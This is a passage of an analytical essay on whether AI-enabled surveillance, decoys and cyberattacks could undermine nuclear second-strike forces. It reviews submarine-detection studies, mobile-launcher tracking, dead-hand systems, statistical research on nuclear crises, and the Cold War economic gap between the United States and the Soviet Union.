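Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) divides the hunt for these submarines into search, detection, identification and tracking, and examines the uncertainty at each stage.

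In his main example, ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. His assumptions favour the hunters, who know which 600,000 square kilometres of sea each target is patrolling, always detect a target within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, and face no interference. Even so, they have only about a 10 percent chance of finding all five within 60 days, rising to 77 percent within 180 days.

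A much richer state could send more hunters. The next table extends Stefanick's example, using the standard formula for a random search.

| Attack submarines searching | Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Time needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 km | about 10% | 390 days |
| 100 | 10 km | over 99% | 39 days |
| 100 | 2 km | 45% | 190 days |
| 100 | 1 km | about 10% | 390 days |

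Ten times as many hunters would make the search far more effective if nothing else changed, but the United States has only about 50 attack submarines in total, so a lagging rival would have years to watch it build a hundred for this one task. The rival could then cancel the increase by cutting the detection range to a tenth. Making its submarines quieter probably wouldn't be enough, because Stefanick expects only small further gains from new designs, so it would also need decoys, jamming and attacks on the hunters. The hunters must also keep following each submarine they find until they have found the last one, which the table doesn't account for.

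Stefanick thinks better algorithms face a basic limit. A detector has to decide, thousands or millions of times an hour, whether a faint sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once per million, it still produces 24 false alarms a day. A more sensitive detector misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. AI can improve this trade-off, but published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

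He also argues that the hiding side may gain more from AI. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters near home, where they can install fixed sensors and continuously collect data on background noise. The same sensors can reveal American submarines that enter. American missile submarines don't need bastions because they are extremely quiet and patrol an area about ten times as large.

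The most important assumption for a growth lead is that sensors will improve in parallel on both sides, and a lead large enough to matter would make it false. Stefanick's evidence on AI is also fairly old, since the Defense Department cleared his text for release in February 2024.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, similarly considers it highly unlikely that missile submarines will come under threat in the coming decades. He makes rough calculations for each proposed technology, a method he describes in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. He finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the real limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Only applying AI to passive sonar, which listens for sounds from the submarine, seems likely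 to help, and the published results suggest gradual improvement.

Pimpale disagrees about satellites. He expects AI to make large constellations of radar and laser satellites affordable, and thinks underwater drones could follow the submarines the satellites find. But Sanchez objects mostly to the sensors, and cheaper satellites would help only if their sensors worked. Stefanick likewise knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines.

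A better objection to studies like Sanchez's, from Press, is that sceptics assess each sensor alone, although navies use them together. A sensor too imprecise to locate a submarine might still narrow the area a patrol aircraft has to search. This is a weakness of examining technologies one by one, but a combined system still needs at least one sensor that can cover a very large area, and Sanchez finds no new sensor that can.

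Some forecasts are much more alarming. According to a 2025 study reported by Chen and led by an engineer at a Chinese helicopter institute, AI could make it nearly impossible for submarines to survive in a future naval conflict. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. But hunting a submarine that has come close to a fleet is easier than finding every missile submarine in its patrol area, so success at the first task would be only weak evidence that the second is possible.

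### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The best evidence against assuming that hidden forces are safe is historical. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green use declassified documents, official histories and officers' recollections to show that American intelligence was much better than most civilian experts believed. In the 1960s, Soviet missile submarines had to sail into the Atlantic to bring the United States within range, which took them through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A network of underwater microphones there detected submarines hundreds of miles away. It could not locate them exactly, but its detections were accurate enough to guide aircraft and quiet American submarines to the right area.

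American submarines sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. They followed so closely that at least three collided with their targets in 1970 alone. Around the same time, the physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that any navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long.

The Soviet Union adapted by putting missiles on trucks and giving its submarines missiles of intercontinental range. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the submarines had these missiles from the mid-1970s, so they could stay in protected waters near home. Long and Green argue that the US Navy remained a threat because it could detect some submarines as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, believed that he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at very short notice.

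Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked, because finding the targets is only part of the problem and much of the evidence from intercepted communications is still secret. But their history does show that a second-strike force can be vulnerable for years while outside experts consider it safe. Press adds that the Soviet Union often didn't know the state of the naval balance. It learned some of what it needed from a spy ring inside the US Navy, a source that a lagging state could not count on.

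### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to reach than submarines but can hide among roads, forests and tunnels. In 1985 President Reagan's government ordered an urgent programme to target the new Soviet mobile launchers. According to an official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. Meeting this goal could still have left a quarter to half of the launchers intact. After the Cold War ended, the United States cancelled the programme's most ambitious project, a stealthy drone that would have watched the launchers continuously.

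Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison because the United States had not studied the Scud force beforehand, and Iraq sent its orders by landline or courier, which left little to intercept. They doubt that a nuclear power would control its weapons this way, because communication would be slow and crews would be isolated. But a lagging state that feared losing its arsenal might accept those disadvantages.

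In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, Thomas MacDonald is more confident that launchers can stay hidden. He builds a qualitative model of how a state might track them by combining satellites and other remote sensors. He concludes that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future. His model does not give a probability of survival, and the "near future" may be short if AI speeds up research. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was less confident. He doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's launchers persistently, but thought the American arsenal was large enough that their survival was not guaranteed even without persistent tracking.

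An example with invented numbers shows why decoys are so useful. Suppose the lagging state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the leader's AI identifies each vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, it finds 95 launchers, mistakes the other five for decoys, and mistakes 45 decoys for launchers. At 99 percent accuracy, it still misses one launcher on average. To have a 90 percent chance of missing none, it must misidentify no more than about one launcher in a thousand. The leader could avoid having to tell them apart by attacking all 1,000 vehicles, but it would need ten times as many weapons as it would to attack only the launchers.

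Netting and movement make mobile launchers harder to locate. In 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting so that satellite images don't show which stretch conceals a launcher. When a launcher moves, earlier sightings go out of date. On open ground, the area a vehicle could have reached quadruples when the time since the last sighting doubles, although roads and the launcher's weight rule out much of that area. The lagging state doesn't need advanced AI to use either method.

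Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe in the interview, thinks AI could help states deceive each other enough to offset improvements in surveillance. For example, it could plan the movements of decoys to resemble real patrols. Stefanick expects AI to help less with deception, at least under water, because navies can already play a recording of a submarine through a loudspeaker.

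Geist also argues that some of the attacker's problems may be too hard to compute, even for extremely advanced AI. Suppose 20 vehicles enter a tunnel network and 20 come out. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match those entering with those leaving, though small differences between the vehicles would let a computer rule out most of them. But if the vehicles look identical to every sensor, even the most intelligent AI could not work out which one carries the missile. Winter-Levy doesn't go as far as Geist on computation, and the limit on information is the safer argument because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

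Press replies that AI is good at finding subtle patterns in noise, as this task requires, and that it will improve as it trains on more data. He also points out that even sceptics expect operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons would survive. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, see the same technologies helping both sides, since they can track mobile forces but also improve deception, navigation and attack warning.

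### Command systems

A state that can't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. According to Lalwani, some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI would do little to help an attacker against such a bunker, because the hard part is destroying it, not finding it.

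Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks. Long and Green cite a report that American intelligence once found a flaw that would have let the United States block the Soviet high command's orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw later. AI could find such flaws faster, but the lagging state could also use AI to look for them. The attacker would also have to keep its access secret, perhaps for years, and could not test the attack on the real network without seeming to start a war.

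Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright but could confuse or delay the response. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an attack on commanders would probably delay retaliation by minutes or hours. A delay that short helps the attacker only if it can find the remaining hidden weapons before the delay ends.

### The leader's advance and the lagging state's adaptation

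Better AI would help the leading state extract more from the images, recordings and intercepted signals it already has, and rivals may not notice. Press warns that submarines could go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most vulnerable without any outward sign. But AI can't extract information that was never recorded, so the leader would also need more satellites, sensors and drones, which a growth lead would pay for.

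Rivals can see this equipment. Stefanick says that any serious attempt to watch whole oceans would be highly visible. Graham and Singer, for example, describe China's "Transparent Ocean" strategy, a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space that foreign analysts are discussing while China is still building it. The lagging state may be in the most danger if the leader builds sensors over many years for weather forecasting, shipping and ordinary naval work, and then develops an AI that suddenly extracts much more from their data.

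Winter-Levy's comparison of speeds can be written as a formula. If the leader needs L years to field a new capability, and the lagging state takes N years to notice and R years to respond, the lagging state is vulnerable for N + R − L years, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The times in the table are invented.

| Leader's project | Lagging state's response | L | N | R | Years of vulnerability |
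|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sensor network | Decoys and new patrol routes | 5 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Large sensor network | New submarines | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Faster-built sensor network | Decoys and new patrol routes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Better analysis of existing data | Decoys and new patrol routes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The lagging state does badly if it relies on slow projects or fails to notice what the leader has done. It could avoid both problems by deploying decoys before it sees a specific threat. This would cost money but would not require good intelligence.

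Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to break out after gaining a sufficient AI lead. In this example, that leaves a window of at most one year, and possibly none. He accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than removing it. But he mainly argues that the leader can answer each countermeasure faster than the lagging state can invent the next.

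Whether he is right depends on how much each move achieves as well as how often each side can make one. Suppose the lagging state introduces a new type of decoy every 18 months, and each new type makes the search ten times harder. If the leader doubles its search capacity every six months, that capacity grows eightfold in 18 months and the leader slowly falls behind. If it triples its capacity instead, the growth is 27-fold and the leader pulls ahead.

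*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that a strike aimed only at finding and destroying the weapons would succeed, but it expects the delay to help only states with their own AI, such as China, and not Russia. This underestimates what a state can do with little AI, since Russia could use the same years to dig tunnels, build decoys and change its patrols. Pimpale also assumes that Russia would have only open models several years behind the best, but by late 2026 the best open models are only months behind. Still, if the leader's capacity kept growing rapidly, these measures might eventually stop working, and Russia would then need AI and the computers to run it.

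Pimpale's timetable for AI already looks too slow, at least for software. He wrote in 2026 that models could complete tasks of about an hour with 80 percent reliability, and he expected them to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI improved as quickly at engineering, his scenario could begin around 2030 instead of the mid-2030s.

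The two to five years that follow would probably shrink less, because the leader would still have to launch satellites, build drones and test them at sea. A state would also have to gain the AI lead first, and the best American and Chinese models remain months apart. The essay predicts that AI will put American military technology years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals, but AI has not yet produced such a lead.

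AI that speeds up research would also weaken the reassuring forecasts. Stefanick and Sanchez look decades ahead, assuming that people will do the research at roughly the usual pace. If AI made undersea research ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two. The ocean would be as noisy as before, and the side hiding its submarines might also benefit from the research, but only if it could keep up.

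### Retaliation without orders from the capital

A state that fears losing its leaders can arrange to retaliate without them. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may include an order to retaliate. This protects the deterrent against an attack on the government in London, but not against an enemy that has found the submarine. The commander need not decide hastily, because a submarine that is still hidden has time to check what has happened.

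Russia's Perimeter, the Soviet-built dead hand system, may respond much faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the usual account, in which Perimeter also fires rockets that broadcast the launch order once authority has passed to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, while in the article's account people remain part of the launch process. A rival planning a first strike would have to take both possibilities seriously.

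These arrangements can fail when there has been no attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. If it usually worked well, a future officer might trust it too much to dismiss a false alarm, as Petrov did, or the government might decide it no longer needed the officer.

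Governments have so far been reluctant to give up control of their nuclear weapons. Long and Green found no evidence that even Pakistan, which faces a much stronger neighbour, had delegated the authority to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state has little reason to automate in dangerous ways if it trusts its second strike, but may accept more risk if it does not.

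Suppose a lagging state sees a 0.1 percent chance each year that the leading state will try to disarm it. An automatic launch system would deter any attempt but has a 0.3 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, so the lagging state is safer without it. If the leading state's new sensors raise the perceived chance of an attack to 1 percent, the same system appears to cut the danger by more than two-thirds, and the lagging state may well build it. A leading state that never intended to attack would then face a 0.3 percent chance each year of losing its cities by accident, or about 6 percent over 20 years.

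## Statistical studies of crises between nuclear-armed states

Political scientists have tried to settle some of these arguments statistically. They list past crises or threats, record which states had nuclear weapons and which side got its way, and look for patterns. Most of their lists stop in 2000 or 2001. Researchers also disagree about which events to include, which explains much of the difference between their results.

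### Who wins crises

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, studied crises between 1945 and 2000 using the International Crisis Behavior dataset. They found that states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail against opponents without them, and that such crises tended to be shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. Downes and Glaser (2024), reviewing this research in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons. They count 79 pairs of opponents in the 2009 study, from 36 crises, in which at least one state was nuclear-armed.

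Beardsley and Asal's companion article, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), reports that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. A lagging state could therefore expect its arsenal to make its rival more cautious about using violence, but not to keep it out of crises.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The data contain 52 observations from 20 crises, with each confrontation counted twice, once for each side. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises. There was also some evidence that the side with more at stake did better. Kroenig's explanation,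 which resembles the case for damage limitation, is that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. If Kroenig is right, a leading state could turn wealth into political influence by building more warheads, long before it could disarm its rival.

However, the benefit seems to fade as the gap between the arsenals widens. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, found that superiority was associated with victory when the two arsenals were of similar size, but not when they were very unequal. They argue that a vastly inferior state will usually give in before a crisis starts, because it risks annihilation. It lets a crisis develop only if backing down would threaten its existence too, and then it will accept a very high risk of war. If they are right, a leading state that built ten times as many warheads as its rival would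 win few of the crises that did occur, but might win many disputes that never became crises.

### Who gives in to threats

A state can win a crisis just by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, study only compellence, using Sechser's dataset of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats were joint, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. They count a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed states made about 50 of these threats, and ten succeeded.

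| Outcome | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Predicted success against non-nuclear targets | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |
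| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The predictions adjust for the balance of conventional power, the two states' history of conflict, the stakes, and whether the challenger displayed its forces. The adjusted gap between 29 and 41 percent is not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann got similar results when they compared the sizes of the two arsenals, when they accepted partial compliance, and when they allowed limited force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

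The unadjusted gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is consistent with nuclear weapons making threats anywhere from 25 points less successful to one point more successful. A large benefit seems unlikely, unless the way states choose their disputes hides it.

Only seven of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists were between two nuclear powers: one Soviet threat against Britain, three Soviet threats against China, two American threats against the Soviet Union and one Indian threat against Pakistan. The challenger had the larger economy every time, and three of the seven succeeded. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 75 percent.

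The other failures include threats against Panama, Cambodia and Afghanistan, which all rejected US demands even though the United States had far more than ten times their output. But the United States could still use force after a threat failed, as it did in 1989 to remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. A low success rate for threats therefore understates what a rich state can get from a non-nuclear one. Force would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state, so a lagging state's arsenal may matter most by making it harder for the leading state to follow a failed threat with an invasion.

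### Why the results conflict

Kroenig reaches different conclusions from Sechser and Fuhrmann partly because he counts different events. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of the observations in the crisis catalogue contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union publicly denounced the operation. The catalogue records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, so Kroenig counts the episode as one nuclear power beating another, even though the Soviet Union faced no American demand and made no concession.

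The studies also measure success differently. Many treat the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States because its coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann record it as a failure because Iraq rejected the demand to leave and the coalition had to fight.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Kroenig compares nuclear powers with larger arsenals to those with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare nuclear-armed challengers to non-nuclear ones. Both findings could be correct if nuclear superiority helps a state defend its position but not extract concessions. If a state used a growth lead to buy more warheads, they would then be more useful for protecting the status quo than for changing it.

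Recoding one case can noticeably change the results. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat against Britain during the 1956 Suez crisis as a success because British forces withdrew. Downes and Glaser call the threat a bluff and think Britain very probably withdrew for other reasons. Reclassifying it would cut the success rate between nuclear powers from three in seven to two in seven. Downes and Glaser also think both sides partly succeeded in the Cuban missile crisis, which win-or-lose coding cannot record. A critique of Kroenig's coding on the policy website South Asian Voices makes a similar point and adds that the data leave out the more frequent clashes between India and Pakistan after 2001.

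### How rare nuclear threats are

Most of these studies test whether having nuclear weapons affects a dispute, but few of the disputes involved a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser count a case as a nuclear threat only if a state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. By this definition, 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear-armed challenger involved a nuclear threat, as did 17 percent of Kroenig's cases and 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's.

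Downes and Glaser find only ten such threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded: the American threat of further atomic attacks on Japan in 1945, the American threat during the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Eight of the ten were aimed at least partly at a nuclear-armed state, and two of those eight plausibly succeeded.

In the earlier brinkmanship example, a success rate of one in four would justify a threat only if the leading state had more than three times as much to lose as the lagging state. But eight cases are too few to estimate the probability reliably, and most of the threats came from a superpower, not from a state that had fallen far behind.

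Downes and Glaser also distinguish nuclear threats that the target expects from those that surprise it. Usually, both governments know about the weapons before the dispute begins. A target that is weak or cares little about the dispute gives in early, so the crises that escalate tend to involve well-matched opponents, and their outcomes are hard to predict. But if a threat comes as a surprise, the target has not already allowed for it, and should be more likely to give in if the other side can inflict much more nuclear damage. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example.

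A rival can watch an AI-driven growth lead develop for years and decide which disputes to avoid, so the leader's wealth might have little visible effect on the crises that still occur. A hidden breakthrough that suddenly let the leader find its rival's submarines would be more like the surprise of the atomic bomb in 1945. Past crises between nuclear powers would then be a poor guide to how the rival would respond.

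### Tests of the stability-instability paradox

Other researchers have asked whether nuclear weapons prevent large wars but encourage small ones. Robert Rauchhaus published influential statistical support for this idea in 2009, estimating that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), Bell and Miller traced the figure to a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In a fuller reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict.

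A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that nuclear weapons have no effect. Suppose that a pair of rivals without nuclear weapons fights an average of one war every 2,000 years, and that researchers have a combined 600 years of data on pairs in which both rivals had them. If the weapons made no difference, there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing no wars. If they halved the rate of war, the chance would be 86 percent, so finding no wars would barely help researchers tell which was true.

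Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one of two states had nuclear weapons. They attributed this to nuclear-armed states expanding their interests rather than to weaker states using the weapons as a shield for attacking stronger ones. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) shows that this result depends heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them in one model, although most pairs have little in common. With other methods, the emboldening effect became much less certain, while nuclear-armed states were consistently less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

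Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. After adding a measure of it, Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. This is the best statistical support for Goldstein and Salib's expectation that competition will move into proxy wars, but it doesn't show whether the richer state would win them or whether its rival would keep tolerating defeat.

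*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compares nuclear-armed states with one another instead of with non-nuclear states, using a new dataset on how stable their nuclear relations were. In the paper's model, conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. A state with a growth lead might therefore feel free to fight limited wars while the lagging state could still reliably retaliate after a first strike. If better sensors later threatened that ability to retaliate, both governments might avoid even small wars for fear of setting off a nuclear one.

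### Concessions that leave no record

All of these studies are subject to selection bias, because researchers observe only the disputes that governments allow to become crises. A growth lead could greatly increase a state's influence and still make its threats look less effective in the data. This example uses invented numbers for 100 disputes before and after one state pulls ahead.

| | Before the lead | After the lead |
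|---|---|---|
| Rival concedes before any threat | 20 | 60 |
| Leader has to make a threat | 80 | 40 |
| Rival concedes after the threat | 24 | 8 |
| Success rate of threats | 30% | 20% |
| Total concessions | 44 | 68 |

The leader now gets its way in 68 disputes instead of 44, but a researcher who studied only the threats would conclude that it had lost influence, because the rivals that still resist are the most determined ones.

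Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this problem in three ways. If nuclear powers made threats only in the hardest cases, a larger share of their demands should concern territory or leadership. The share was smaller, at 51 percent for nuclear-armed challengers and 72 percent for others. When Sechser and Fuhrmann examined high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately, they found that nuclear weapons gave no consistent advantage. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave much the same result. These checks make their conclusion more credible, but sorting disputes by subject is a crude way to measure how much each government cared.

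Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have produced many silent concessions. A target that expects a nuclear threat can wait to see whether it comes, and can usually still give in afterwards. Anything valuable enough to justify a nuclear threat would also be hard to hand over unnoticed, and they know of no examples. Their argument is good for nuclear threats, but it doesn't extend to the smaller concessions a rich state might obtain through trade or investment. Those concessions, such as quietly dropping a tariff or ending arms sales to a neighbour, may never appear in a crisis dataset.

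### Economic gaps in the data

The studies by Kroenig and by Sechser and Fuhrmann control for conventional strength to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, so they are not designed to measure what a larger economy adds. Studies of this kind commonly measure conventional strength with an index that combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military personnel and military spending. By 2000, the index ranked China above the United States, although the American economy was more than eight times as large at market exchange rates. A country that pulled ahead by building chips and robots might rise very little on this index.

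In the seven threats between nuclear powers that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, the challenger's economy was always less than ten times the size of the target's. India's economy was at least five times the size of Pakistan's in 2001, and its threat failed. The data end before North Korea had nuclear weapons, so they don't include its confrontation with the United States, where the economic gap was far wider. Downes and Glaser examine the threats those two countries made in the 2010s, but classify them as deterrence and leave them out of their count.

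These studies almost entirely omit economic pressure. Sechser's dataset includes only demands backed by a threat of military force, so a state that threatened to withhold chips or close its markets would not appear in it. A comparable study of sanctions would have very few nuclear-armed targets. South Africa faced sanctions while it secretly had nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan faced them after their 1998 tests, and North Korea and Russia have faced them more recently. The sanctions had different aims, and the arsenals ranged from a few bombs to thousands, so an average success rate would mean little.

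Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects more broadly that researchers treat unique crises as interchangeable and leave out the personalities, miscalculations and accidents that decided them. Acton and Panda attribute the lack of conclusive evidence to the scarcity of crises in which nuclear use was plausible. More sophisticated statistics cannot fix this. Speed is a further problem in applying these studies to a growth lead. The economic gaps between nuclear powers in these datasets changed over years or decades, which gave governments time to adjust their demands and forces. No past crisis took place while one side was pulling ahead as fast as the leader does at the end of the growth-equation example.

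## Historical cases of wide economic gaps between nuclear rivals

Histories of individual rivalries cover uses of wealth that are missing from crisis datasets, such as arming a rival's enemies or waiting for the rival to weaken. In the five cases below, the richer side's economic output ranged from less than twice to about a thousand times the poorer side's.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

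For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its economy was several times the size of the Soviet Union's. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* shows the ratio falling below 3 to 1 by 1949 as the Soviet Union recovered from the war.

The United States got some of what it wanted. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. But he kept Eastern Europe, where the Americans had wanted free elections. In June 1948 he also cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the United States, Britain and France from turning their occupation zones into a West German state.

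The blockade was milder than it could have been. Soviet forces left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars that guided the Western airlift, and let food and coal reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin gave up after almost a year and confirmed the Western right of access to Berlin. The creation of the West German state went ahead.

*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the American bomb. Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". According to the chapter, however, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response during the Berlin crisis itself.

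One reason the United States did not demand more was that its arsenal was weaker than it looked. It had 13 warheads in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so readying all 50 would have taken 25 days. In a simulated attack that General Curtis LeMay ordered in late 1948, no crew hit its target.

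The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilising. The Western powers could field about ten in Europe. American planners expected to lose most of the continent within months, bomb Soviet industry from a distance, and then raise an army to retake the lost territory. The Soviet Union's ability to overrun Western Europe limited American demands much as a small second-strike force would have.

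American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that they did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. They also thought they had more time, since American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A state that expects its lead to last has little reason to risk using it, and may not realize its mistake until the lead is gone.

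### The Soviet Union to 1991

Nobody knows exactly how large the Soviet economy was. Deseret News' *How strong is Russia really* reports that the CIA put it at about 60 percent of American output, which would make the American economy 1.7 times as large. Soviet economists who visited Washington in 1990 put it at 14 to 28 percent, which would make the American economy 3.6 to 7 times as large.

The United States wanted to prevent further Soviet expansion, avoid a nuclear war and end Soviet control of Eastern Europe. By 1991 it had achieved all three. The Soviet Union had not been invaded and still had its nuclear arsenal, but its allies had left in 1989 and its own republics were leaving.

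Nuclear weapons probably explain much of the absence of war. They could not hold the Warsaw Pact together, because Moscow could hardly threaten the Poles, Hungarians and East Germans who were abandoning it with nuclear attack. They may even have made the Soviet retreat easier. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said in 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war. Mikhail Gorbachev had tens of thousands of warheads when he accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. The arsenal made another invasion from the west very unlikely, so the Soviet Union had less need of a buffer. West Germany also offered 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion, largely to rehouse the departing Soviet troops.

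If a secure nuclear arsenal makes territory abroad less important to a state's defence, a richer rival may be able to buy concessions there that it could never have forced.

### Whether the arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union

According to a popular account, which Pacific Forum summarises, Washington deliberately drew Moscow into a military competition it could not afford, and President Reagan's missile defence programme brought about the Soviet Union's final collapse. If this is right, a leading state can spend until its rival collapses, without having to defeat the rival's arsenal.

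If one state's economy is ten times the size of its rival's, the rival has to spend ten times as large a share of its output to match the leader's military spending. If the leader spent 7 percent, the rival would have to spend 70 percent, which no state could sustain for long.

The Soviet defence burden was much lighter than that. A declassified CIA assessment put Soviet defence spending at about 14 percent of output, against 7 percent in the United States, and found that the Soviet share had been roughly constant since 1965. On the CIA's figure for total output, the Soviet Union spent about a fifth more on defence than the United States. If the visiting economists were right about the size of the economy and the CIA was right about the amount spent, defence took between 30 and 60 percent of Soviet output. The upper end is hard to believe, so at least one of the estimates was probably far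 off.

If the Soviet Union had cut military spending from 14 percent of output to the American 7 percent in the mid-1960s and invested the difference, its growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year higher at first, and less later. After twenty years, its economy would have been at most 15 percent larger, raising it from 60 to 69 percent of American output. These estimates use the conventional assumptions that the capital stock is worth three years' output and that each 1 percent of extra capital raises output by 0.3 percent.

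This leaves out some of the damage, since defence also took many of the best engineers and more than a quarter of all machinery production. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found some evidence that defence spending "modestly contributed" to the country's poor growth. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found an econometric error that substantially changes their results, so the study can't support a precise estimate. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes a 1983 CIA paper that listed the priority given to the military as one cause of the industrial slowdown, alongside shortages of raw materials and energy, congested railways and poor planning.

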